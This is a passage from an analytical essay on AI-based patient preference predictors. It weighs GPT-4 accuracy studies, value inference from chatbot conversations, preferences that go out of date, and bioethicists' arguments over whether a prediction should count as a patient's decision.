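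Whether 70.6% is good depends on how evenly the participants split, because predicting the more common answer for everyone might have done nearly as well. A single question about resuscitation also leaves out a lot. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises predictors for ignoring the setting, the timing and the relationships around a decision. For example, someone might accept a ventilator for a week but not for a year.

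The two GPT-4 studies did use a language model, but their patients were synthetic. In the kidney study, the researchers fitted a statistical model to real patients' answers, drew a set of preferences from it for each synthetic patient, and used those preferences to generate the patient's choices. A synthetic patient has the same preferences throughout and never becomes frightened or tired. It also has no relatives whose guesses could be compared with GPT-4's. Cheng and colleagues describe GPT-4's accuracy on the cancer choices as comparable to surrogates', but those surrogates answered different questions about different people.

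GPT-4 predicted the cancer choices correctly 53% of the time when given five of a patient's earlier choices, little better than a coin toss, and 64% of the time when given ten. In the kidney study it reached 75.5% with a single earlier choice, which suggests that most patients would have given the same answer to many of the questions. Testing it with no earlier choices would have shown how much of its accuracy came from information about the individual.

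Dickerson and colleagues' result is less encouraging for the personalised version. A small model fitted to twenty of a person's judgments predicted that person's other judgments well, but showing the same twenty to language models barely helped. Earp and colleagues propose further training, which might work better than putting examples in a prompt.

Results outside treatment decisions are also mixed. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), models predicted how people would rate messages about quitting smoking, and information about each person raised accuracy from about 30% to between 40% and 45%. In one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a language model built to imitate particular people correctly predicted fewer than 60% of their choices. Earp and colleagues cite a more successful study, in which a model given interviews with people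 reproduced their survey answers about 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the model would match 68% (0.85 × 0.80).

### Values drawn from a month of chats

A model might also learn what someone values from ordinary conversation, without questions about treatment. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, with an average of 159 messages each. In a two-hour interview, the participants then looked at the AI's conclusions about their values, its explanations for those conclusions, and its answers to questions on their behalf. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

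The participants had also filled in a 57-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire, and the AI predicted their answers only moderately well. It overestimated how much they cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. People may talk more about what they choose for themselves than about customs they take for granted, which would explain both errors. If the AI made the same errors with our patient, it might exaggerate how much she would give up to stay independent. It might also underestimate a religious reason to accept treatment, and tradition tends to matter more to older people.

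Some participants complained that the AI gave too much weight to things they had mentioned in passing, missed cultural nuances, or relied on stereotypes. They were more willing to accept an answer given on their behalf when it matched both their opinion and how strongly they would have expressed it.

People can also be wrong about how well a model represents them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build AI agents to represent their preferences about home energy. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well, and some thought it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when Fell gave the people and their agents the same new questions separately, their answers matched only in part. The agents' answers were more alike, more decisive and more abstract than the people's.

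NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page about a prototype in Singapore, gives 86.7% agreement between participants and an early version of the system. The prototype uses a person's responses to imagined scenarios to learn how she weighs longevity, comfort, independence and being a burden to others, then suggests treatments that fit. This is the most impressive figure for a medical predictor, but it calls for caution. It would mean much more if participants chose before they saw the suggestion than if they saw it first and agreed. It also needs to be compared with how well their relatives would have guessed their choices.

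### Preferences that go out of date

A patient will often have written much of her text before she became ill. Our patient might have emailed a friend at 65 that she would never let a stranger wash her, but people often revise such views once they live with the condition. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude old material, such as social media posts from more than a decade ago. That would remove outdated opinions but not supply newer ones, and very ill people may write little.

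Even a record of what she said about treatment can go out of date. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care stayed stable. For a yes-or-no choice, if changes of mind are unrelated to the predictor's errors, its accuracy on what the patient wants now is

accuracy now = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*)

Here *a* is how often the predictor correctly identifies the patient's earlier preference, and *s* is the chance that the preference has not changed. The second term covers cases in which the predictor got the old preference wrong but the patient has since changed her mind. With *a* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.7, accuracy falls to 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Even a perfect record of the earlier preference would be right only 70% of the time.

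The same limit applies to an old advance directive, and to a daughter who remembers what her mother said ten years ago. A model might do better than either if it learned the patient's values and used them to work out what she would prefer in her new circumstances. The frail people in Etkind and colleagues' study mostly kept valuing independence even when their top priority changed. But nobody seems to have tested whether predictions based on values stay accurate longer than predictions based on past choices.

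Such a test would be difficult, because nobody can ask the patient when the decision must be made. Earp and colleagues point out that if she recovers, the illness may have changed her so much that her answer no longer shows what she would have said before. They suggest studying people who are likely to soon lose the ability to decide. Researchers would make a prediction from earlier material, ask the person shortly before she loses that ability, and ask again if she recovers. Testing people whose writing mostly predates their illness in this way would show how much the age of the material matters.

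### A prediction is not the patient's decision

Funer and Hempeler object that even a very accurate prediction is only evidence of what a patient would choose. Following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they argue that an advance directive is also a choice the patient has made. On this view, a directive deserves more weight than a prediction even if both are equally likely to match what the patient wants, much as a signed contract binds people but a good forecast of what they would sign does not. They would put more effort into helping people write directives.

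Earp and colleagues accept that a directive should come first, and propose the predictor for cases where the patient has no directive or it doesn't cover the situation. Such cases are common. Funer and Hempeler themselves cite studies in which between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital could not decide for themselves when a key decision had to be made, and many people have never written a directive.

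Patients can also have preferences about who or what guides the decision. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people who imagined being unable to decide after a car accident. Of these, 78.9% would want doctors and relatives to use a predictor, and 15.2% would not. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 people who had been surrogates supported the idea. If a patient would want a predictor used, that is a reason to consult one on her behalf, but this reason doesn't apply to the minority who object.

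Several of the bioethicists who responded to Earp and colleagues suggest using the predictor earlier, to draft an advance directive while the patient can still correct it. Our patient could read the model's prediction that she would decline the treatment, add that she would accept it if her daughter didn't have to do the washing, and sign the corrected version.
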